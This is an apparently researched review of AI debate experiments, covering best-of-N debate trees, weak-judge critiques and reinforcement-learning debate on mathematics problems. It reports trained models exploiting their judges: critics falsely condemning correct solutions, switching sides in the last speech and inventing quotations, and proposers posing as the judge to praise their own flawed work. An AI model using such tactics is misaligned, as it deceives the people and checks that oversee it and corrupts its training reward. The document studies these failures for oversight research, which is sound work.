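Thinking raised accuracy on all three kinds of question. Debate did better than thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI but worse on Lean, and the researchers suggested that writing Lean proofs depends mainly on long uninterrupted reasoning. Even with thinking, accuracy fell on two of the three kinds of question as the proposer selected harder against the judge. A model that thinks for longer produces better solutions, but a judge with the same weaknesses can still pick the wrong one.

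Debate can only choose among solutions the proposer has already written, while thinking can produce a proof that would not otherwise have been in the pool. Thinking should therefore be the better use of tokens when good solutions are rare, and debate when they are in the pool but hard for the judge to recognise.

However, the control matches the length of a single debate, not the total computation. A solution's value in the full tree draws on 50 critiques and 1,000 rebuttals, which is far more text than the proposer had for thinking. The result shows that debate's advantage on code and puzzles doesn't come just from a longer transcript, but it doesn't show that debate would win if both methods had the same total budget.

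### Looking for an effect of a stronger critic

The original argument for debate gives the critic a central role because a stronger critic should find flaws that a weaker one misses. When Arcadia Alignment increased the critic from best-of-1 to best-of-10, accuracy rose on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions. On these five, the critic could sometimes compute an input on which the program gave the wrong answer, and selection favoured critiques that included one.

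One of the five questions concerned a random walk on a tree with N arms, each M steps long. The program had to find the average number of steps needed to visit every point, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) from the single worked example in the problem. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, decided the formula matched them, and then insisted it must fail for larger ones. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic tried two arms of length 1, where the formula gives 6, and said the right answer was 4, and the judge's score fell to zero.

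The formula does fail on this input, but the right answer is 5. The walker reaches one end in one step, then needs four more on average to reach the other. The winning critique gave a real counterexample but the wrong value for it, and the judge accepted it. The mistake was harmless here, but a judge that misses it could also accept a bad calculation against a correct program, and best-of-N would select that critique too.

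On another question, strengthening the critic lowered accuracy. The proposer's program used a search method that is only reliable if the cost falls to a single minimum and then rises. In its strongest critique, the critic made the reasonable objection that rounding could create several local minima. But the program gave the right answer in every example the critic worked through. Even at best-of-10, the critic could not produce a working counterexample, so selection favoured critiques that were persuasive for other reasons.

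Across all the questions, the gains and losses averaged out to no clear effect. Without rebuttals, the effect of critic strength on LiveCodeBench was noisy or negative. With rebuttals, it appeared mildly positive when the proposer was also selecting heavily, but the 95% confidence intervals were too wide to confirm this. The researchers say their results don't settle whether strengthening the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

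The method makes a small effect hard to detect. Under best-of-10 from a pool of 50, the selected critique has a 65% chance of being among the top five and an 18% chance of being the top one. An estimate that depends so heavily on a few critiques is noisy, and the noise increases with the critic's budget, where a larger effect might appear. The number of questions was also small. If the true effect varied across questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over ten questions would have a standard error of about 6 points.

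The unoptimised critic is also stronger than it sounds, because at best-of-1 a solution's value is its average score over all 50 critiques. The experiment therefore compares averaging 50 critiques with favouring the harshest of the same 50. A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post reported that averaging more critiques improved accuracy a lot, while using the extra critiques to find the harshest added little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

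This seems plausible, since a single critique may miss a bug or invent one, and averaging removes much of that randomness. It also qualifies the conclusion that a prompted critic is enough, because fifty critiques from an ordinary critic were enough in these experiments, but one might not have been. In training, a proposer might get only one critique of each solution, which would make its reward noisier, although some of the noise would average out over many solutions.

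### How far best-of-N can stand in for training

Arcadia Alignment presented the tree as a way to test debate formats with little compute before a training run. One objection is that best-of-N uses only about as many samples as a single step of reinforcement learning, while training takes many steps. The researchers replied that a training step changes the model only slightly, whereas best-of-N selects the preferred outputs directly. In their experiments, the proposer's win rate rose by more than 20 percentage points, and exploitation of the judge was sometimes visible by best-of-10. Both results suggest that the selection was strong enough to show some of the effects of training.

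The usual measure of how far selection moves a model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Rank all of a model's possible responses by score, and let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Best-of-N multiplies the probability density at u by N·u^(N−1). If there are no ties, the divergence from the original model is the integral from 0 to 1

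∫ N·u^(N−1) · ln(N·u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N−1)/N.

This formula gives 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 1.84 for N = 16, the budget in Khan and colleagues' main comparison. (A nat is the unit of divergence with natural logarithms.) At N = 10, no response becomes more than ten times as likely as before. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of N, much larger values soon become impractical to reach. For example, 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples.

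Even these figures may be too high. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula's value grows without limit. A model with only two equally likely responses behaves this way because selection can at most double the probability of the better one. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) accordingly uses the formula as an upper bound. The gap between the formula and the true divergence should be small for long programs, which are nearly all different, and larger for puzzles on which many attempts give the same grid.

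The comparison with training has theoretical support. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that, in the limit, best-of-N is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a constraint on how far the model may diverge from the original. Arcadia Alignment also cites work by Gao and colleagues in which accuracy followed a similar curve under both methods as the model won more often, but reinforcement learning went further along that curve. On this view, whether accuracy is rising or falling at best-of-10 is more informative than its level. The researchers caution that the comparison is less straightforward with two players.

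The largest difference between reinforcement learning and best-of-N is that training on one question changes how the model answers the next. Best-of-N starts afresh each time and can only find a trick that the model already happens to use on that question. Reinforcement learning can reward the same trick on thousands of questions until the model uses it everywhere. When Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a judge's reward alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell.

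The researchers regard success with best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for success with reinforcement learning. It seems clear that it isn't sufficient, but it is more doubtful that it is necessary, because a critic that can't find a counterexample in ten attempts might learn to find one with training. The lack of an effect from critic strength here is therefore only weak evidence about a trained critic.

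The experiments also differ from a realistic training run in other ways. The main judge had to answer in one word, because the method needs a smooth score for ranking the branches. The debaters had no private reasoning, again to save money. Without it, a critic lists flaws before checking them and often withdraws several before it reaches a real one, by which time the judge may have stopped believing it. A critic that could reason first might benefit more from a larger budget, or might have less need for one. The researchers did not test how sensitive the results were to the debaters' instructions.

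### When the critic is free to agree

In Arcadia Alignment's debates, the critic attacks every solution, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that the critic objects. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic decide whether to agree with the proposer. They compared pairs of models to find out when a critic helps a weaker judge, but did not vary the debaters' budgets.

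The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on the same project, added olympiad-style mathematics. The judge saw one of four things: the proposer's solution alone, the solution with the proposer's further arguments (consultancy), the solution with one critique, or a full debate with speeches from both sides.

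The researchers measured macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Each F1 score combines the share of solutions in that class that the judge identifies with the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right. A judge that accepts every solution scores only 0.378 if 60.8% of solutions are correct.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
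|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
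| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate was clearly better than consultancy in five of the eight rows, but it was substantially better than showing the judge the solution alone in only four. Consultancy sometimes made the judge worse, especially in mathematics, where the judge became too willing to agree with the proposer. With the gpt-oss models on mathematics, debate's advantage over consultancy only made up for this harm.

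A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments asked whether macro-F1 overstated the benefit of debate, since it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly balanced. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the larger Qwen pair on code. Random verdicts with the same acceptance rates as the real judges would have differed in macro-F1 by only about 0.01, compared with the measured gap of 0.14. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 percentage points on that task.

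### A critic that classifies better than the judge

On code and puzzles, debate helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or less than a percentage point better. The debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairs, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

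The judge also had to use the critique well. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' written reasoning behind correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairs, judges did so in 91–100% of the full debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% in consultancies to 53% in debates.

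This explanation is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairs. The successful pairs were also the most capable, and the two conditions either both held or both failed in each pair, so the data can't show whether either condition would be enough alone.

Checking did not protect the judges well when the critic was wrong. The figures below are the judges' recall, the share of cases they identified correctly.

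| Debater / judge | Recall when the critic is right | Recall when the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The drop was largest for the larger Qwen pair, where debate had helped most on code and the judge had nearly always appeared to check the arguments. *When does debate help a weak judge?* concludes that the judges are probably often accepting the critic's view without checking it, though they were told to verify solutions themselves. The review of judges' reasoning could easily have missed this, because its figures covered only correct verdicts.

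Some of the drop must also come from the questions, since questions that mislead a strong critic are likely to mislead a weaker judge too. A fairer test would compare the judge's recall with and without the critic on the same questions. The critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots that a critic from another family would not have.

Improving the judge had little effect once it had a critic. On code, Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. Macro-F1 rose from 0.661 to 0.801 when the judge saw only the solution, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 percentage points to 3.3. With the original judge, simpler instructions halved the lead to 7.3 points, because the original instructions had made the judge too likely to reject correct solutions.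 With both the stronger judge and the simpler instructions, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

The steady score for debate suggests that the critic's ability to classify solutions sets the limit. This may help explain why extra critic samples did so little in Arcadia Alignment's experiments. Best-of-N selected the critiques that lowered the judge's score most, whether or not the solution was wrong. If these critiques lower the scores of correct and incorrect solutions by the same amount, the solutions' ranking and the proposer's choice don't change.

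### Why rebuttals mattered in only one of the experiments

Elasky and colleagues found that the first critique accounted for nearly all of debate's benefit. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94–99% of cases. Spending more computation on a second consultant instead of a critic didn't reproduce the benefit on code. Macro-F1 stayed about the same with the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller one.

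Rebuttals did help in Arcadia Alignment's experiments on code and puzzles, probably because of the critic's instructions. A critic that must attack every solution will make many false objections to correct ones, and the rebuttal is the proposer's only chance to answer them. A critic that is allowed to agree has less need to invent flaws. The critics' mistakes in the other experiment were mostly endorsements of bad solutions, which a proposer has no reason to correct. Neither experiment tests what rebuttals contribute during training.

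Letting the critic agree also makes the format less like the debate Irving and colleagues proposed. The researcher who had questioned macro-F1 objected that it was closer to a grader with extra help than to adversarial debate, and that oversight depends on how the adversarial version performs. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format was collaborative and said they wanted to train models on both versions. Their results show that a weak judge can benefit from a better-informed second opinion, but they provide less evidence about what happens when the critic is rewarded for winning. A critic that gains by attacking correct solutions may not keep the accuracy that made its opinion useful.

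## Reinforcement learning on MATH problems with a weak judge (Wells et al., 2026)

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic against each other on mathematics problems, rewarding the critic for winning. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but a weak judge became much worse at telling which were correct.

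### Two debates, a floor and a ceiling

The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model. The weak judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller one. For comparison, the researchers also used the debaters' own model as a stronger judge. Neither judge changed during training. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a dataset of competition problems.

In the two-turn debates, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic attacked it. The four-turn debates added a rebuttal by the proposer and a closing speech by the critic. Each debater reasoned privately before its first speech, and each speech or piece of reasoning could be at most 768 tokens. The researchers had considered having both debaters propose solutions, but the two often wrote essentially the same one and then either agreed or argued about trivial details.

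Wells and colleagues compared debate with two runs that had no critic. In the first, called consultancy, the judge scored the proposer's solution alone. They expected this to be the floor, because a weak judge would give noisy rewards and the proposer might learn to exploit the judge. The second run, which served as the ceiling, rewarded the proposer for matching the known answer. If debate worked well, its accuracy would stay close to this ceiling.

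Each training step used 64 questions and eight debates per question. Training made a proposer's response more likely if its reward was above the average for the eight proposers on the same question, and the same rule applied to critics. The researchers estimate that 100 steps of four-turn debate cost about $250.

### Better solutions and worse verdicts

| | Llama 3.1 8B judge | Qwen3-30B-A3B judge |
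|---|---|---|
| Proposer accuracy | Rose in every run, with both debates between floor and ceiling | Rose in every run, with no clear separation between them |
| Judge accuracy, four-turn debate | Fell sharply after about 50 steps | Fell more slowly and less far |
| Rejection of correct solutions, four-turn debate | Rose sharply | Rose gradually |

The runs with the Qwen judge probably had such similar results because this judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training. Rewarding its approval was therefore nearly the same as rewarding correct answers, so a critic could add little.

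The fall in judge accuracy came mainly from correct solutions that the judge rejected. In those debates, the honest side was losing.

Self-play training on QuALITY had slightly raised judge accuracy. The format may partly explain the difference. In an assigned-answer debate, a trick that works for either side largely cancels out, since the honest debater can use it as often as the dishonest one. In proposer–critic debate, the critic always argues for rejection. If training teaches critics a trick that proposers can't match, the judge will reject more solutions, both correct and incorrect.

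### How the proposer can learn from a judge that rejects nearly everything

Wells and colleagues suggested that the proposer has an incentive to write the best solution it can, even when the judge will probably reject it.

Suppose the proposer writes eight solutions to a question, five correct and three wrong. It earns 1 for each solution the judge accepts and 0 for each one the judge rejects. The table gives the expected results before and after the critic learns to win.

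| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a correct solution | 90% | 10% |
| Judge accepts a wrong solution | 30% | 2% |
| Judge accuracy | 82.5% | 43% |
| Average reward | 0.675 | 0.07 |
| Correct solution's reward, relative to average | +0.225 | +0.03 |
| Wrong solution's reward, relative to average | −0.375 | −0.05 |

Afterwards the judge is wrong more often than right, but correct solutions still receive a higher reward than average, so training continues to favour them. A solution that the judge accepts is also slightly more likely to be correct than before (89%, up from 83%).

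The proposer learns more slowly because the difference in expected reward between a correct and a wrong solution shrinks from 0.6 to 0.08. In 56% of such groups, the judge would reject all eight solutions, so the proposer would learn nothing from them.

Judge accuracy can also fall because the proposer is improving. If the judge keeps accepting 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones while the share of correct solutions rises from 62.5% to 90%, the judge's accuracy drops from 43% to 19%. This happens because a judge that rejects nearly everything is right mostly about wrong solutions, and a better proposer produces fewer of them.

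Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a general condition for learning from a checker that makes mistakes. Let D be the probability that the checker accepts a correct solution minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one, and let p be the share of solutions that are wrong. In their model, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (D/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except D is positive, so the sign of D decides the direction. If D is above zero, the wrong solutions gradually disappear, and if it is below zero, they take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose or fell as the formula predicts. Their algorithm divides rewards by σ. Wells and colleagues described subtracting only the average, which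 would replace D/σ with D and leave the sign unchanged.

In the example, D is still positive after the critic has learned to win. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers, explains that subtracting the group's average removes the part of the reward that correct and wrong solutions share. A critic therefore slows the proposer's learning only if it narrows the reward gap between correct and wrong solutions, and stops it if the gap closes.

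This reasoning assumes that the judge treats all wrong solutions alike. But a model can learn to trigger systematic errors, as *Checking the Checkers* also points out, though it can't learn to trigger random ones. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions, 15% of wrong solutions written in a particular style, and no other wrong solutions. If a fifth of the wrong solutions have that style, the judge accepts 3% of wrong solutions overall, so D is positive. But solutions in that style earn the highest reward, so training will make them more common. Once nearly all the wrong solutions have the style, D is negative. Proposer accuracy kept rising in the MATH runs, so the proposer probably hadn't found a style like this by the end.

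### How the critic won

When Wells and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution, even correct ones, repeatedly calling them inadequate or incomplete in emotive language. In the four-turn debates, it also learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the closing speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Llama judge seemed unable to resist this. The critic learned the same behaviour with the Qwen judge, but took longer to do so.

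The researchers blamed two rules of the game. The critic speaks last. It also gains only by persuading the judge that a solution is wrong, so it has no reason to admit when one is correct.

The first rule rewards false accusations, and the way the researchers compared critics probably made this worse. The eight critics in a group attack eight different solutions to the same question. If all eight solutions are correct, the critics' rewards differ only in how far each one misled the judge, and training reinforces the critic that misled it most. A proposer that gets a question right 90% of the time will write eight correct solutions in 43% of groups. As the proposer improves, more of the critic's training consists of attacking correct solutions.

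The critic's switch from agreeing to attacking is good evidence for the second rule, since agreeing first makes sense only if nobody can answer the later attack. But the critic also speaks last in a two-turn debate, where it speaks only once. Wells and colleagues described the fall in judge accuracy only for four-turn debates, so it is unclear how much of the fall depended on the closing speech.

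Neither rule explains why the judge accepted the accusations. A judge that checked each accusation against the solution would not have rewarded the critic for false ones. The slower decline with the Qwen judge suggests that the judge's ability matters at least as much as the rules.

Training by Kenton and colleagues in 2026 provides a partial test, because their critic was also rewarded only for rejections and, in the two-turn version, spoke last. They instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because attacking earned more reward. This supports the first half of the diagnosis and suggests that the format used by Elasky and colleagues, in which the critic may agree with the proposer, would not stay collaborative if training rewarded the critic only for rejections. But Kenton and colleagues' judge remained reliable for much longer when the critic had a word limit,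 so the two rules don't inevitably ruin the verdicts.

The evidence about speaking last is less clear. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, its verdicts worsened more slowly when the proposer could give a rebuttal. But a rebuttal both takes the last word from the critic and gives the judge another speech to read. The proposer also didn't use its last word especially honestly, and learned to write in capitals and accuse the critic.

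### Changing the rules

Wells and colleagues proposed changing the game by heavily penalising the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and by having both sides make their closing statements simultaneously so that neither can wait for the other to finish. They also wondered whether the judge's three possible verdicts were the right options for this task.

Simultaneous closing statements would remove the reward for changing sides at the end, but the critic would still gain by attacking correct solutions. The penalty addresses that incentive, but it requires someone to decide which critiques are spurious. The proposer has an incentive to call all of them spurious. If the Llama judge decides, the penalty depends on the same judgement that the critic has already learned to manipulate.

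Rewarding the critic for a correct verdict would encourage it to be honest, but this requires known answers, and training may be slow even with them. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic trained to classify the solutions itself did so reasonably well, so it could recognise correct solutions but had trouble persuading the judge.

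The researchers did not know whether such repairs would produce a robust game or whether subtler problems would keep appearing. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. It studied prover–estimator games, in which one model makes a case and another estimates how likely its claims are to be true. The trained agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou concluded that good incentives at a game's equilibrium don't guarantee that training will reach it.

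Wells and colleagues also suggested that a dishonest critic might be acceptable when only the solutions matter. That is defensible as long as correct solutions keep receiving more reward than wrong ones, which developers could check during training by including some questions with known answers. They should measure the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions, because judge accuracy alone would have made training look like a failure in one run where the proposer was still improving.

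### How much the accuracy gains support debate

The published curves come from one random seed. Wells and colleagues said their other experiments were consistent with these curves, but that they had not yet run a larger analysis. They advised against drawing strong conclusions from the gain in accuracy.

Better instructions may also explain part of debate's lead over consultancy. Before training, the researchers ran test debates to find wording under which the proposer's reward tracked the correctness of its solutions. They did this more for debate than for consultancy, and acknowledged that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result. They also put little effort into adapting the instructions for the Llama judge, so the judge could have been easier to manipulate. The debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth, and the researchers had not tested the effect of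 removing it.

The choice of questions is another problem. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that the Qwen model had largely mastered both solving MATH problems and judging solutions before training. They thought this was why Wells and colleagues had limited it to 768 tokens, which lowered its accuracy and left room for improvement. Some of the gain may have come from learning to finish a solution within the limit. Consultancy could teach this too, because even a weak judge can see that a solution stops halfway. That would help explain why accuracy rose in every run, but not why debate did better than consultancy with the Llama judge.

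The most important missing comparison, and one that Wells and colleagues said particularly interested them, is a run in which the proposer trains against a fixed critic. Without it, the advantage over consultancy could come from simply having a critic, and training the critic may have contributed nothing except the false accusations. This is a serious possibility because a stronger critic had no detectable effect on proposer accuracy in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments.

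In *RLAC*, however, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a critic together on factual writing and programming, and found that a critic that learned during training worked better than a fixed one. But their method still included some verification of the outputs. A critic has to find real errors to succeed if its objections are checked reliably, whereas the critic on MATH only had to convince Llama.

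## Reinforcement learning with a word-limited critic (Kenton et al., 2026)

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a training experiment in which the judge's verdicts remained much more reliable than they had on MATH. They too trained a proposer and a critic against each other on mathematics, with a weaker model as judge, but they limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They wanted to know whether a critic can prevent reward hacking, their term for a model learning to exploit the judge that rewards it.

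### One model in both roles

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic under different instructions, so training in either role changed the same weights. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed. The questions came from a private set and resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers trained on half of the questions and used the rest for validation.

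The judge got 66.7% of the validation questions right on its own. The debater started slightly below this level but soon overtook it, so the reasoning gap between them opened during training. The researchers chose this setup because they expect AI companies to use one generation of models to supervise the training of the next.

In the main version, the proposer writes a solution, the critic replies once, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. Both debaters first reason in private, with no word limit. The judge votes eight times on each debate, and the proposer's reward is the share of votes that accept its answer. If six votes accept, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The two rewards add up to 1, which creates the same incentives as a zero-sum game. If the critique exceeds the word limit, the critic also receives a penalty proportional to the excess.

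To train both roles at once, the researchers pick one turn of the debate at random. The model plays the debate once up to that turn, then writes several alternatives for it, and the debate continues from each alternative to its own verdict. Only these alternatives affect the weights. Alternative critiques therefore all attack the same solution, whereas on MATH each critic in a group faced a different one. This makes the comparison fairer, since no critique wins just by facing a worse solution, but critics still have an incentive to attack correct solutions.

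The researchers ran two comparisons. In one, the judge scored the solution without a critic. In the other, which served as an approximate ceiling, a program rewarded the proposer for matching the known answer. The debate runs used the known answers only for evaluation.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Suppose the proposer writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct, and the judge decides as follows.

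| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 63 (true positives, TP) | 7 (false negatives, FN) |
| Wrong solution | 12 (false positives, FP) | 18 (true negatives, TN) |

The judge is right 81 times out of 100. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Here the score is (63 × 18 − 12 × 7) / √(75 × 70 × 30 × 25), or about 0.53. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1.

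Now suppose the proposer learns to persuade the judge, which then accepts 69 of the 70 correct solutions and 27 of the 30 wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 72%, but the coefficient falls to 0.20 because acceptance is now only weakly related to correctness. The coefficient would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject nearly everything. Kenton and colleagues therefore treated a falling coefficient as the sign that one side or the other was exploiting the judge.

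The coefficient is closely related to D, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions, whose sign decides whether a proposer learns the right thing in Rad and colleagues' model. If c is the share of solutions that are correct and a is the share that the judge accepts, then

MCC = D × √[c(1 − c) / (a(1 − a))].

Both measures are positive for the same judges. In the example, D falls from 0.50 to 0.09.

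### A small gain in peak accuracy

| Training | Peak accuracy on validation questions |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with known answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

This percentage is uncertain because it is the ratio of two small differences. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the recovered share would be 23%. If the peak with known answers were 75.9%, the lower end of its interval, the share would be 66%. The ceiling also comes from a single training run.

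The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is too high. They treated several sampled answers to the same question as independent, although such answers tend to be right or wrong together, depending on how hard the question is. A probability of 99.87% corresponds to a difference of about three standard errors. If the correlated answers carried only a quarter as much information as independent ones, the standard error would double and the probability would fall to about 93%.

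Pooling runs also adds some uncertainty. The figure without a critic combines three runs that differed only in their random seed, while the debate figure combines four runs with different word limits and instructions. Peak accuracy was similar across the debate runs, varying about as much as it did across the runs without a critic.

### Accuracy that lasted

Kenton and colleagues considered what happened after the peak more important than the two-point gain. Without a critic, the judge's coefficient fell steadily and accuracy declined while the reward kept rising. With debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

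Comparing peaks favours the method without a critic, because it assumes that training stops at the right moment. The researchers could find that moment because they knew the correct answers. A developer training a model to summarise long documents or do open-ended research would not have them, and would see only a rising reward. A method whose performance stays near its peak would therefore be useful even if that peak were no higher.

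The researchers tested whether the debaters were still learning by matching each checkpoint with opponents from 5% of the run earlier or later. Later proposers won more often against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, while later critics won more often against a given proposer for roughly the first 25%. After those points, neither side clearly improved, and the researchers saw no sign of the two cycling through strategies.

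Both debaters therefore became stronger while the judge's verdicts remained reliable. This is better evidence for debate than the MATH runs, but it shows that the judge could still tell correct solutions from wrong ones, not that stronger debaters made it better at doing so. The later part of training is also a weaker test than its length suggests, because debaters that have stopped improving put little new pressure on the judge.

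### What the proposer learned without a critic

The model trained without a critic learned to write approving comments as if they came from the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. It also used more authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

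One problem concerned a secretary who receives nine letters during the day, in numerical order, and always types the one on top of the pile. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch, before any more typing, so the order depends only on which of the first seven letters remain. That gives 2^7 = 128 orders. But letter 9 could arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it already. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, which gives 704 in total.

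After making a mistake, the proposer wrote a long passage in which an imaginary critic found no flaws and an imaginary judge praised the logic. The real judge repeated the faulty reasoning step by step and accepted it.

Late in training with a critic, the proposer no longer behaved this way, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but also raised trivial ambiguities, such as whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. These trivial objections sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

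In one debate, the proposer had correctly solved a problem about logarithms that form a geometric sequence. The critic claimed the solution mishandled the case where the first term is zero. The judge checked the algebra, found that the proposer had handled this case correctly, and accepted the answer.

### Whether the critic has to train

The MATH runs did not include a fixed critic for comparison. Kenton and colleagues tried fixed critics in preliminary experiments and found them no better than having no critic. They concluded that training the critic is essential.

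This seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, in which a prompted critic provided most of the benefit and strengthening it added nothing detectable. Both results may be right, because reinforcement learning can move the proposer towards solutions that a fixed critic handles badly. Arcadia's tree also had 50 critiques per solution, compared with one in these training runs. But Kenton and colleagues gave few details of the fixed-critic runs, so the result of those runs should count for less than the main comparison until someone repeats the experiment with the same critic, fixed in one run and trained in the other.

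Two other ways of helping the judge failed. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and chose between them, in the hope that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. The proposer exploited this judge faster than the ordinary one, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the second, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the formatting took effort away from the mathematics. Letting the judge declare a draw in debates did not help either.

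### A weaker judge, and players told to mislead

The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. It then had little chance of solving a problem itself and had to depend on the debaters.

Without a critic, the proposer quickly exploited this judge. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's coefficient, and a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched the standard judge's accuracy without a rebuttal. The weakened judge's coefficient started lower but declined about as fast as the standard judge's, which suggests that the speed of the decline matters more than the starting level for keeping accuracy high. In preliminary runs, the rebuttal did not help the standard judge, since it already performed well enough without it.

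The arguments were less encouraging. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The judge was easily swayed when there was no rebuttal, but paid more attention to the mathematics when there was one, even though the proposer's replies were often little better than the accusations. In one case, the critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a correct derivative. The proposer restated the calculation, and the judge accepted the solution.

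These results agree with Kenton and colleagues' view that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the debater. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school mathematics without debate and found that better judges were fooled less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings). Wang could not determine whether the pace of exploitation depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap between judge and model.

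In other runs, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it did so, often clumsily, and once it wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower than usual but rose to a similar peak, with or without a critic. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This fits the idea that honesty is easier for the proposer, at least on problems it can learn to solve. With the standard judge, debate again kept accuracy high for longer than training without a critic.

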